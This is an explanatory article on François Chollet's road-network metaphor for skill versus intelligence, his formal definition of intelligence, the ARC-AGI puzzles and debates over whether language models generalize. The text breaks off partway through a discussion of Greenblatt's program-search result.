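# Chollet's road network and road-building company: a metaphor for skill and intelligence

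## What Chollet's metaphor says and where it comes from

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, compares skill to a road network and intelligence to a company that builds roads. In an August 2024 keynote, which Metacast transcribed, he said that skill is not intelligence and described the difference as "having a road network versus having a road-building company". A network connects places that somebody chose in advance, but a company can connect any two places when the need comes up. He uses the comparison to argue that large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gain skill as they grow without gaining general intelligence.

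Chollet created Keras, a free software library for building neural networks, and worked at Google for nine years before leaving to start a company, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post that introduces the keynote. According to his website, the company is called Ndea, and he co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs competitions around the puzzles he designed to tell intelligence from skill.

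### Wording and dates

The earliest known dated use of the metaphor is in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman on 30 August 2020, the date given in Podpage's *#120* (2020). Chollet was describing a programmer who studies chess and then writes a program that plays it. He told Fridman that the intelligence is in the programmer's work, and that the program only records the result and fails at Go until a person steps in. He then warned against confusing a single road, which runs from one point to another, with a road-building company, which can make a path from anywhere to anywhere else. He had started from the distinction between "intelligence, which is a process, and the output of that process which is ...", a line quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024).

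Chollet expressed the idea behind the metaphor a little earlier, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He imagined an engineer who solves an IQ-test question and writes the solution as code. He argued that the code is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" used to write a proof.

In June 2024 Chollet made the same point with a different metaphor, in the podcast interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. When Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why larger models would not become generally intelligent, he answered that people who expect this are "confusing skill and intelligence". He later likened intelligence to the pathfinding routine in a strategy game, which has to plan a route using a map that is partly hidden and partly out of date. He said that a player with a complete map could memorise every route from A to B and would not need pathfinding.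 He returned to the road-building metaphor two months later, at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle.

By then Chollet had changed the single road to a network. One road is enough to represent a chess program, which does one thing, but a language model can write code, translate and pass exams. With a network, Chollet can grant that a model has any number of skills and still deny that it has general intelligence, which the road-building company represents, even though someone might well think that so many skills add up to it.

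Chollet used the metaphor again in "How We Get To AGI", a talk whose video getAbstract's *François Chollet* (2025) lists under 3 July 2025. The online magazine The Decoder reports that he compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to places that have none. This version contrasts two activities, while his usual version contrasts a road network with the company that builds it. The 2025 wording may be the reporter's paraphrase, because Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of the same talk, still mentions the company and the network.

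### What each part stands for

Chollet names the network, the company, and the places A and B. The rest of this table follows from how he uses them.

| Part | In a person | In a program |
|---|---|---|
| Road | One learned skill, such as long division | One routine that handles one sort of problem |
| Network | Everything the person can already do | Every routine that coding or training has put into the program |
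| Destination | A task the person wants to get done | A task that a user sets |
| Company | The ability to learn unfamiliar things | Whatever produces new routines, which may be the engineers and not the program |
| Building | Working out an unfamiliar problem | Putting together a new routine for a task that no stored one fits |

The two columns differ most on the company. When a person plays strong chess, we can safely infer a company from the road. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it, using an ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. The same inference fails for a program, because engineers may have done the thinking and given it a finished road. Chollet blames this difference for much of the confusion between the process and its product. In people the two always come together, so it is easy to see the product in a machine and assume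 the process.

The metaphor does not quite fit Chollet's description of intelligence as a process, because a company is an organisation that can carry out a process, and it remains a road-building company even when it is building nothing. *On a measure of intelligence* notes the same problem and suggests that the process he means may be the acquiring of skill. In that case, building is the process and the company is the standing ability to do it. This reading also fits better with the definition in his 2019 paper, where intelligence is how efficiently a system gains new skills.

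The metaphor leaves out the materials that builders need. Chollet told Patel that working out a new procedure takes building blocks, and that he was not setting memory against reasoning. In the keynote he proposed what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, which holds that most of the world, though it looks endlessly new, is a recombination of a small number of patterns, much as a few bits of coloured glass make all the pictures in a kaleidoscope. An intelligent system extracts those patterns from its experience and recombines them to handle something unfamiliar. Old roads therefore help with building new ones, but Chollet denies that owning many roads amounts to being able to build.

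Chollet sees the difference between skill and intelligence as a matter of degree, although the metaphor suggests two separate categories. He told the Seattle audience that systems lie on a spectrum between fixed skill and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### A driver in a strange city

One driver has driven a van along the same dozen routes for years and makes no mistakes. Another can arrive in a city she has never seen, read the signs, back out of a dead end, work out which side of the river she is on and reach the address. When nothing changes, they look equally good, and the van driver may be faster. The difference shows only when a bridge is closed or the city is new.

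The example conveys the main idea, but it is more modest than Chollet's metaphor. Both drivers use roads that other people built. The capable driver works out a new route on those roads, while Chollet's company builds a road where there was none, so she is closer to the pathfinding picture he gave Patel.

Finding the way in a strange city is still driving. In the keynote, Chollet himself uses driving to illustrate how widely a single skill can apply. He says that someone who learned in the United States should be able to move to London and drive on the other side of the road, and that a driver who can manage only inside a fixed area is less intelligent. In the 2019 paper, he classes a car that could drive itself anywhere under "broad generalization", which covers one field of activity, and reserves "extreme generalization" for systems that can take on entirely new kinds of task. A closer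 match to the road-building company would be a driver who reached a coast with no bridge and learned to sail.

### Minsky's goal and McCarthy's

The metaphor reflects an old disagreement about the goal of AI research. Chollet attributes one side to Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, who in 1968 defined AI as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Under that definition, progress means getting machines to perform more of these tasks. Chollet sees a similar view in the aim, common among large technology companies, of building a system that can do most economically valuable work.

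Chollet attributes the opposing view to John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, who wanted machines to do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for". A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else meets Minsky's definition for chess and does not meet McCarthy's. In terms of roads, a follower of Minsky counts the places the network already reaches, while a follower of McCarthy tests whether a road can be built to a place that is not on it.

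Chollet sides with McCarthy, but he notes in the paper that the sentence attributed to McCarthy is a paraphrase by José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI. He also told the Seattle audience that McCarthy did not say exactly that. McCarthy believed that better knowledge bases were the way to generality, which seems similar to building more roads in Chollet's metaphor. The distinction would still hold with other names attached, but it is Chollet's way of dividing the field and should not be read as a debate the two men had in these terms.

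In the keynote, Chollet matched the pair with an older one, Charles Darwin and the philosopher John Locke. Darwin stands for the view that the mind is a collection of particular skills supplied by evolution, and Locke for the view that it is a general learner that starts out blank. Chollet placed himself nearer to Locke and McCarthy. However, in 2019 he judged both pictures of the human mind probably wrong, and he holds that people start life with some basic knowledge on which their learning builds.

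### What a language model fixes in advance

A large language model is a mathematical function with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developers feed it text from much of the web and have it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When a prediction is wrong, a procedure called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. This first and largest stage of training is called pre-training. Before release, the developers adjust the weights again in further rounds, many of which use corrections from human workers.

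A model's weights stay fixed after training. In the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes the frozen model as a kind of static database that can retrieve what training put into it and blend neighbouring items, but does not change with use. In the metaphor, the roads are built during training, and construction stops at release. A user can still type in new information, and the model's answer will depend on it. Chollet and his critics disagree about whether this ever amounts to building roads or only to picking among existing ones.

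Test-time adaptation is any method by which a system changes its state or builds a new procedure while it works on a task. One such method is test-time training, in which the system runs more gradient descent on the examples that come with a task, adjusting some of its weights to fit them. Chollet told Patel about Jack Cole, a competitor on the ARC puzzles, who tuned a small language model afresh for every test problem.

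Search can work without changing the model's weights. The system generates many candidate chains of reasoning, or many short programs, and looks for the best. Programs are convenient because the system can easily check each one by running it on the examples and seeing whether it produces the right answers.

Patel suggested to Chollet that enthusiasts for larger models also wanted this kind of adaptation, and saw it as a fairly straightforward addition to a model that was already large. Chollet replied, "It is everything." In his view, a pre-trained model that adapts during the task has at least begun to build roads.

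### An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle

A test of road-building needs destinations that no existing road reaches. In 2018 and 2019, Chollet made a set of puzzles to be such destinations, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose original version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle typically starts with three or four pairs of small grids, in which every cell has one of ten colours. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid, and a rule, never stated in words, turns the first into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the output, cell by cell, in a small number of tries.

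In one puzzle from the public training set, the inputs show irregular green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. Each output is the same as its input, except that every black area completely enclosed by green cells is now yellow. Most people see this rule quickly, partly by noticing which areas stayed black, and can then apply it to a new grid.

Solving the puzzle takes only a grasp of inside and outside. Chollet limited the puzzles to what he calls core knowledge: objects, numbers, basic geometry and topology, and the idea that some things act towards a goal. He left out language and everything else that people have to be taught, so a solver who knows more facts should have no advantage. He also gave each puzzle its own rule, so that practice on one should be of little use on the next. He told Patel that this protection is imperfect, because someone who generated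 puzzles by the hundreds of millions would eventually cover enough of the hidden test to score highly from memory.

A text-only model receives each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. Patel objected that a person would struggle with that format too. Chollet replied that the format could not be the obstacle, because the grids are small enough to read as text and a model tuned on some of the puzzles does well on slight variations of them. He said the models of 2024 failed because every new puzzle required an unfamiliar rule.

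## The definition of intelligence behind the metaphor

Chollet set out the argument behind the metaphor in his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that we can learn little about a system's intelligence from its score on a task unless we also know what the system started with and how much practice it had. A developer can raise the score by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it more examples. With no limit on either, the developer can give the system as much skill as they like.

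### Skill that developers can buy

Chess is the classic case. Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". That inference was reasonable for people, who learn the game with general abilities such as memory and planning. But engineers who know in advance that the task will be chess can represent the board as a grid of numbers, write in the rules and a method for judging positions, and have the computer search through millions of moves. The resulting program plays superbly without any of the general abilities that made chess look like a good test.

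Practice can substitute for built-in knowledge. Chollet's paper discusses OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level after about 45,000 years' worth of games against itself. When the public got access to it, some players found ways to beat it within days.

At the extreme, a system could store an answer to everything, like the machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could build such a machine, but it would converse perfectly and still have no intelligence by Chollet's definition.

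### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalization difficulty. ARC Prize still uses this definition and describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans".

The paper turns the definition into a formula. With most of the subscripts removed, it reads:

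```
I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · sum over C of ( p(C) · GD / (P + E) ) ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | One task from the scope, which is the set of tasks that the evaluator cares about |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as good enough at that task |
| ω | A weight for how much the evaluator values the task |
| C | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, with everything the system meets, does and gets as feedback |
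| p(C) | The probability of that curriculum |
| GD | Generalization difficulty |
| P | Priors |
| E | Experience |

The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill. A second version of the formula replaces the fixed requirement with the highest skill the system can reach.

Chollet measures GD, P and E using algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from mathematics. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and suppose someone has to write S from scratch.

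Priors (P) are the share of that work that a full description of the untrained system would save. If the system already contains a fifth of what S needs, P is 0.2.

Chollet calculates experience similarly, but over the course of training. At each step, he measures how much the new data reduces the part of S that is still missing. He then adds up these reductions and divides the total by the length of S.

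Generalization difficulty is the share of S still missing once you have both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is high when doing well in the test requires very different behavior from doing well in training.

Dividing by the length of S puts all three quantities on the same scale, so that a long, complicated task does not automatically outweigh a short one. It also means that experience counts only new, relevant information, rather than all the data the system receives. A million copies of a chess game add nothing once the system has absorbed the first, and weather reports add nothing to a chess player's experience. New, relevant information counts whether or not the system makes good use of it. If the system fails to absorb something and has to see it again, the information counts again.

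Priors (P) affect the score in two ways. They increase the denominator, and they limit generalization difficulty (GD) in the numerator, because the system cannot later lack information it had at the start. Leaving aside small constants, GD can never exceed 1 − P. A chess program whose engineers hard-coded the whole solution has priors close to 1 and generalization difficulty close to 0, so its score is close to 0 however well it plays.

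### An invented comparison

In an example with invented numbers, two systems reach the same skill at one task, each through a single course of training, and ω and θ both equal 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ratio | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1 |

A and B tie on a leaderboard that records only skill, but A scores twenty times higher by Chollet's formula. This is because B's training covered nearly everything the final test required, while A had to generalize far beyond its training from much less information.

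If A's developers build in more knowledge, raising its priors from 0.2 to 0.6, its generalization difficulty can be at most 0.4. With the same experience, its ratio falls to 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The system is better equipped for the task, but its score has dropped to a quarter of its previous value. The ratio also has no upper limit, so a score of 2 is meaningful only for comparing systems on the same scope.

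### Where the metaphor departs from the formula

In the metaphor, generalization difficulty is the rough ground between the roads that training provided and the destination. Priors are the equipment and know-how the company starts with, and experience is what it learns from surveying the site. A good company crosses a lot of rough ground with few priors and little experience.

The formula gives every system a number, so it fits the spectrum Chollet described in Seattle better than the contrast between a road network and a road-building company does. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little information about how intelligent the system is.

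Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, keep Chollet's distinction but make it less sharp. They call intelligence a "meta-skill", a skill for making other skills, and observe that skill and intelligence can replace each other when every condition is known in advance. A government needs the road-building company only because it doesn't know every journey its citizens will make. If it did, it could build all the roads and then close the company.

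Old roads make later ones cheaper to build, but they are harder to fit into the metaphor. Chollet's formula counts anything relevant that a system learned before it met a task among its priors for that task. An old road therefore lowers the company's score for reaching a new destination, even though it helps the company get there. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate the ability to build, but the score is then a poor guide to which company to hire, since a client would usually choose the one with more equipment.

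The formula also measures only how efficiently a company uses information. Two companies that start with the same equipment and see the same surveys get the same score, even if one takes a week and the other a century. Chollet acknowledges this in the paper and says an evaluator could also include efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk.

### Can anyone calculate it?

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, because there is no general way to prove that a shorter program does not exist. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value.

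He also shows that the result depends on the programming language. If the missing part of a solution has length 1 in one language and the whole solution has length 100, generalization difficulty is 0.01, which makes the task nearly trivial. In a language where every program is a million symbols longer, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, so generalization difficulty is almost 1 and the same task counts as nearly as hard as possible.

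Gurevich grants that an evaluator could fix one language, chosen to contain as little built-in information as possible. That deals with the second problem but not the first. Choi, who uses the same mathematics for a different definition, responds to the first problem by calling the true complexity an ideal that real observers approach as they find shorter descriptions. Searching for shorter programs does give better upper limits on each length, but nobody can tell how far these limits are from the true lengths. Generalization difficulty is one length divided by another, so upper limits on both do not limit the ratio.

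Other researchers have looked for a calculable version of generalization difficulty. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) considers how likely a candidate solution, drawn at random from those that fit the training data, is to work on new data. The less likely this is, the more the system needs an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards certain kinds of solution. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) cites Chollet's definition and replaces earlier upper limits on the required bias with a method that computes it for a given set of candidates. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (2024) proposes measuring tasks by the size of the arithmetic circuits that solve them, but notes that circuit size may not match what people mean by generalization. These methods help with the top of the fraction, but an evaluator would still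 need to put numbers on the priors and experience of a person or a large neural network.

Hackett raises a more practical difficulty. An evaluator could fix the skill level and compare resources, but engineers would then build to that level by whatever means they had. The evaluator could instead fix the resources and compare skill, but the resources of systems with completely different designs are very hard to add up. Chollet avoids this problem by testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. If nobody could prepare, a high score should be evidence of efficient learning, and the evaluator doesn't need to calculate the formula.

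Hackett doubts that this can work for long. Developers need some information about a test to build anything for it, and that information also helps them guess its contents. This seems a good reason to keep replacing the tests, and to treat any score as weaker evidence the longer developers have been able to study the format. The objection does not show that Chollet wants to measure the wrong quantity.

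### The choice of tasks and starting knowledge

The formula doesn't specify which tasks belong to the scope or how to weight them. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people and makes human intelligence the reference point. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition anthropocentric and argues that a definition for comparing people with machines should favour neither.

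However, a definition of intelligence has to favor some scope of problems, because one with no preferred scope would rank every system the same. Pfister and Jud cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better than others only on problems with some regularity, and only if it assumes that regularity. This argument justifies having a scope, but not the human one in particular. Chollet chooses the human scope because human intelligence is the only general intelligence we know well enough to compare anything with.

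Chollet's list of core knowledge, the human priors that his puzzles allow, is also open to dispute. Pfister and Jud point out that several puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which are not on the list. They also find it unclear how far the listed ideas extend, since addition is on the list and multiplication, division and prime numbers can be derived from it. If the list leaves out something that people bring to the puzzles, a machine that lacks it will look like a worse learner than it is.

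### Is learning the whole of intelligence?

Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is "a manifestation" of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to it. He asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, about Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model but should explain what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

Some rival definitions leave learning out. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a system that can no longer learn as intelligent in any field where it reliably produces correct answers, and treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension. Choi divides the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of its description. A multiplication table has to grow with every new problem, but a short set of rules covers all of them, so Choi says that the rules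 "know" multiplication and the table only memorises it. Choi's definition therefore allows a finished set of rules to be intelligent, whereas in Chollet's metaphor the rules are a road and the intelligence belongs to whoever wrote them.

Choi and Chollet disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. Choi's definition distinguishes a good road from a million separate paving stones, which Chollet's formula was not meant to do. Chollet's definition covers whether a system writes its own rules or was given them, which is the difference that matters when the task is new.

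Chen objects that if intelligence is learning efficiency, people become less intelligent as they grow up, since studies have found that children learn better than adults. Chollet can accept part of this. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence from crystallised intelligence, which includes accumulated knowledge, and fluid intelligence does tend to decline during adulthood. But this reply suggests that Chollet has defined fluid intelligence, and that the everyday word "intelligence" covers more.

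Chen also objects that machines can already take in hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time, so the definition would rank them far above people. This confuses speed with efficiency. The formula ignores time, and it gives a lower score to a system that needs more useful information. Chen says the definition assumes unlimited data, but the formula counts all relevant data against the system. Chen's point that learning curves can cross is stronger. One student may reach 90 percent quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes first. Chollet's formula handles this by requiring the evaluator to choose a skill level, but the ranking may then depend on the choice.

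Hackett thinks the definition omits having goals of one's own, which is more basic. On this view, an intelligent creature changes itself to protect what it already wants, while a system that learns whatever an examiner rewards is closer to a dog bred to learn tricks. Chollet's formula does take the task as given. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar job, but it leaves out the ability to decide which jobs are worth doing.

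### A definition for one kind of puzzle

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, warns that Chollet's approach may define general intelligence too narrowly, around a single class of abstract puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real gap. Aguilera Briones finds this reply reasonable, but it addresses only systems that fail. A system might pass only because it is good at that kind of puzzle.

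Pfister and Jud explain that this could happen because every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can be solved by combining operations from a small, fixed set, and a solver can check each combination against the examples before it answers. Most other problems don't have this form. For example, someone planning a long journey has to decide what matters, such as money or time, before comparing routes, and can't test the whole journey in advance.

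These objections apply more to the puzzles than to the definition, which mentions no puzzles and allows any scope. Pfister and Jud keep the idea of efficiency but want it to cover more variety. In their definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. They also outline a new test with a much wider range of unknown tasks.

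## The argument that language models have skill without intelligence

Nobody can work out Chollet's formula for a language model, so his case against these models rests on a separate argument about what their test scores show. He made it most fully in his June 2024 interview with Patel. He did not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. A system can score highly on familiar tasks by using stored patterns.
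2. A pre-trained language model retrieves and recombines stored procedures, and its weights stay fixed while people use it.
3. ARC puzzles are new to the model, so they test something other than stored patterns.
4. Making models larger barely raised their ARC scores.

Therefore, pre-training at greater scale gives a model more roads but not the ability to build them.

The conclusion is only about pre-training. Chollet told Patel that the best systems would probably combine a language model with a search for programs, and he did not argue that a system containing a language model could never build roads.

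### Scoring highly from memory

Patel brought up GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems on which leading models already scored about 95%. One problem describes a class of 30 in which a fifth of the students are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11, and asks how many are some other age. The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3, or 11. Patel argued that a model has to reason about fractions and combine several calculations to solve it. Chollet replied that the model only needs to put the new numbers into a stored template for problems of this kind. He accepted that this is reasoning in one sense, but the sense he cares about is putting together a new procedure when no stored one fits.

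Patel also mentioned a study in which the company Scale wrote fresh questions in the style of GSM8K. Some models did much worse on them, which suggests that they had memorised the originals. The Claude and GPT models did just as well as on the originals, so they probably weren't reciting answers. This result is still consistent with Chollet's explanation, because a fresh question in the same style fits the same template.

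Patel thought Chollet was applying a double standard, since nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorised" algebra. Chollet accepted the comparison. He said that most of what people learn in school is memorisation, and that someone who learns to add is storing a procedure. But he added, "We have a memory, but we are not a memory," meaning that people can also do more than memorise.

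The first step is hard to deny because it is only about where a high score can come from. It removes one reason to think that language models are intelligent, but gives no reason to think that they are not.

The two men were also closer on economics than they first seemed. Chollet agreed that memorisation could automate almost any work in which nothing changes. But he thought that programmers meet new problems all the time, and that an employer who unknowingly hired a language model as a programmer would find out "probably on the first day". He predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

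### Retrieving or building

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of "vector programs", small procedures it picked up from text written by people. In his account, the model responds to a prompt by fetching the matching procedure and running it on the input.

Chollet gave Patel the example of the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples on the web, but failed at a shift of nine. The general procedure is equally easy for every shift, so he concluded that the models had stored particular cases. He cited no study. Patel answered that people have the same weakness.

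The fixed weights do not settle the question, because a model can pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel's best example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving a dictionary and a grammar book for it. Patel said he could not do the same with a Spanish dictionary. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its vast training data.

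He may have been right, but he could have given the same reply to any success. The reply is also very hard to test, because nobody can search a training set for something as loosely defined as a template.

Patel also suggested that enough retrieval might turn into building. He pointed to grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and, after much more training, begins to get new ones right. He asked why, if training can turn memorised sums into the skill of adding, it couldn't also turn many skills into a general ability to learn.

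Chollet agreed with much of this. A model has a limited number of weights, so it has to compress what it learns by expressing new procedures in terms of pieces it already has. He said this leads to generalization, but only locally. He sees the model as a very large curve fitted to its training data and reliable only near that data. To generalize further, he would search for programs directly, trying combinations of basic operations until one reproduces the examples. Such a search can learn from two or three examples, whereas gradient descent needs a great many. Its weakness is that the number of possible combinations quickly becomes enormous.

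Program search and language models both recombine stored pieces. Chollet told Patel that program searches for ARC typically combined 100 to 200 basic operations into long programs, while a language model had millions of pieces but combined them only in simple ways. He called the difference "a matter of degree". That concession implies that enough recombination would amount to road-building. He could still argue that the models of 2024 recombined too little, and his evidence was ARC. A short Python program can solve a typical ARC puzzle, so a model that could write even simple new programs internally ought to solve it.

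When Patel asked why larger models need fewer examples to learn something, Chollet also conceded that they have more reusable building blocks. This need not mean that larger models are more intelligent, even though he defines intelligence as learning efficiency, because his definition treats those blocks as priors and discounts what a system achieves with their help. He added that the advantage lasts only while the new material resembles the old.

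### Weak reasoning or misread grids

ARC can support the argument only if models fail because the puzzles are new. Several experiments suggest that the text format was a large part of the problem, though Chollet had dismissed Patel's objection about it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested GPT-4 on 50 of the easier ARC puzzles. An older program without a language model could solve all 50, and GPT-4 solved 13. They also made simpler puzzles in two versions that differed only by a quarter turn. In a text grid, the cells of a horizontal bar come one after another, while those of a vertical bar are on separate lines. For one type of puzzle, GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 horizontal versions and 1 of 50 vertical ones. The rule was the same in both, so the difference must come from how the model processes the grid.

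Xu and colleagues then used a separate program to list the objects in each grid. With these lists, GPT-4 solved 48 of the horizontal versions and 49 of the vertical ones, and its score on the 50 ARC puzzles rose from 13 to 23. The lists may have done more than help GPT-4 read the grids, since for each puzzle the program divided up the grids in whichever way best suited the solution. Even with this help, GPT-4 failed more than half of the ARC puzzles, which had been chosen for being easy.

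Patel had expected models that could take in images to do much better, but the early ones did not. Xu and colleagues tried the image-reading version of GPT-4 on the same 50 puzzles, and it solved 2. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, also found a large gap between people and both versions of GPT-4. Part of the reason may be that the models could barely read the puzzle images. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o failed every time it was asked to copy a small grid from an image into text.

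In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (December 2024), the blogger anokas found that language models did worse as grids got larger, but people did not. The blogger then doubled every row and column in 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions, although it had shown that it could find the rules by solving the originals. It may have misread the larger grids or made mistakes while writing out the longer answers.

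Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning. They had a model describe each image in words, one at a time so that it could not compare them, and then solve the puzzle using the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20%. The researchers also read the models' failed attempts and attributed about 80% of them to errors in perception.

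That 80% is probably too high. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so when a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, the failure counted only as a misreading. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, failures to find the rule rose from 4 to 9 when the descriptions reduced perception errors. GPT-4o also still failed four out of five puzzles.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the puzzles as turning one image into another, without language. Wang and colleagues say this approach brought large gains, but it also includes further training on each test puzzle. It therefore supports both Chollet's view that models need to adapt during the task and the view that they need to see better.

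Together, the experiments show that ARC scores from 2023 and 2024 understated how well language models could reason. But even with better descriptions of the grids, ordinary pre-trained models scored well below people, so misreading the grids cannot explain the whole gap.

Some puzzles were also less new than Chollet had intended. He told Patel that a few resembled one another, and that the public ones were on GitHub, where developers collect training data. This would tend to raise the models' scores, so their low scores are more striking.

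### Larger models, similar scores

The figures for the last step of the argument are now out of date. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores of models given the puzzles in a plain prompt. Chollet added GPT-4.5's score in a talk on 16 June 2025, which The Decoder reported.

| Model | Year | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | 4.5% |
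| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | About 10% |

The GPT-3 score is for the public evaluation puzzles, and the other 2024 scores are for a set the organisers had not published. According to getAbstract's summary of the talk, models had grown 50,000-fold while scores rose from 0% to about 10%. Chollet contrasted these scores with more than 95% for people. He drew the same conclusion later in 2025, in his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*. According to its abstract, large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization".

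The human figure of 95% is too high for an average person. It fits the first two people to try the private puzzles, who scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people, who averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles and 76.2% on the easier training ones. A model that scores 10% is still far below the average person, but it would not need to reach 95% to match most people.

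Patel doubted that low scores would stay low. On other tests, he said, models' scores had risen slowly to 30% or 40% as developers used more computing power, and then quickly. A model may find the right approach long before it can reliably finish a problem, and its success rate can go from one in a thousand to one in ten without much effect on the overall score. ARC scores are especially unlikely to show this kind of progress, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet said this was an empirical question.

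The scores in the table fit both Chollet's view that larger models were not getting better at new problems and Patel's view that the models were improving below the level the test could detect. One way to find out which view was right was to let a model try each puzzle thousands of times.

### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

Ryan Greenblatt did this in June 2024, after a colleague heard about ARC from Patel and thought that language models could surely do better. Patel told Chollet during the interview that an early attempt with Claude 3 Opus had scored about 25%. A few days later, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reported 50% on a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles.

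The method had four stages:

1. Greenblatt showed GPT-4o each puzzle as images and as several kinds of text, including lists of connected shapes and of the cells that changed between input and output. The prompt also contained worked examples of careful reasoning, which he had written by hand.
2. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule and wrote a Python program to carry it out. It did this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
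3. The system ran the programs on the puzzle's examples and picked the 12 most promising failures. GPT-4o saw what each of these had actually produced and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that got every example right voted on the answer to the test grid, and the system submitted the three most popular answers.

The work took six days and about $40,000 in fees to OpenAI. Greenblatt got 25% using his simplest prompt and 1,024 programs per puzzle, without corrections. Better prompts and more programs raised this to 37%, and adding corrections raised it to 50%. With his best prompt, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. He estimated that the full method would need around two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%.

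Greenblatt later qualified the title's claim that his result was "SoTA" (state of the art). He had compared it with a record of 34% on the private puzzles, which turned out to be harder than the public ones, and the system that set that record scored about as well as his on the public puzzles. Readers also worried that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles in training. When the organisers ran a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle, it scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the unpublished set, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its performance. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the unpublished set when it answered directly.

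Greenblatt thought that the result counted against Chollet. He argued that these three claims cannot all be true:

- Reaching about 50% on ARC takes at least a little learning on each puzzle.
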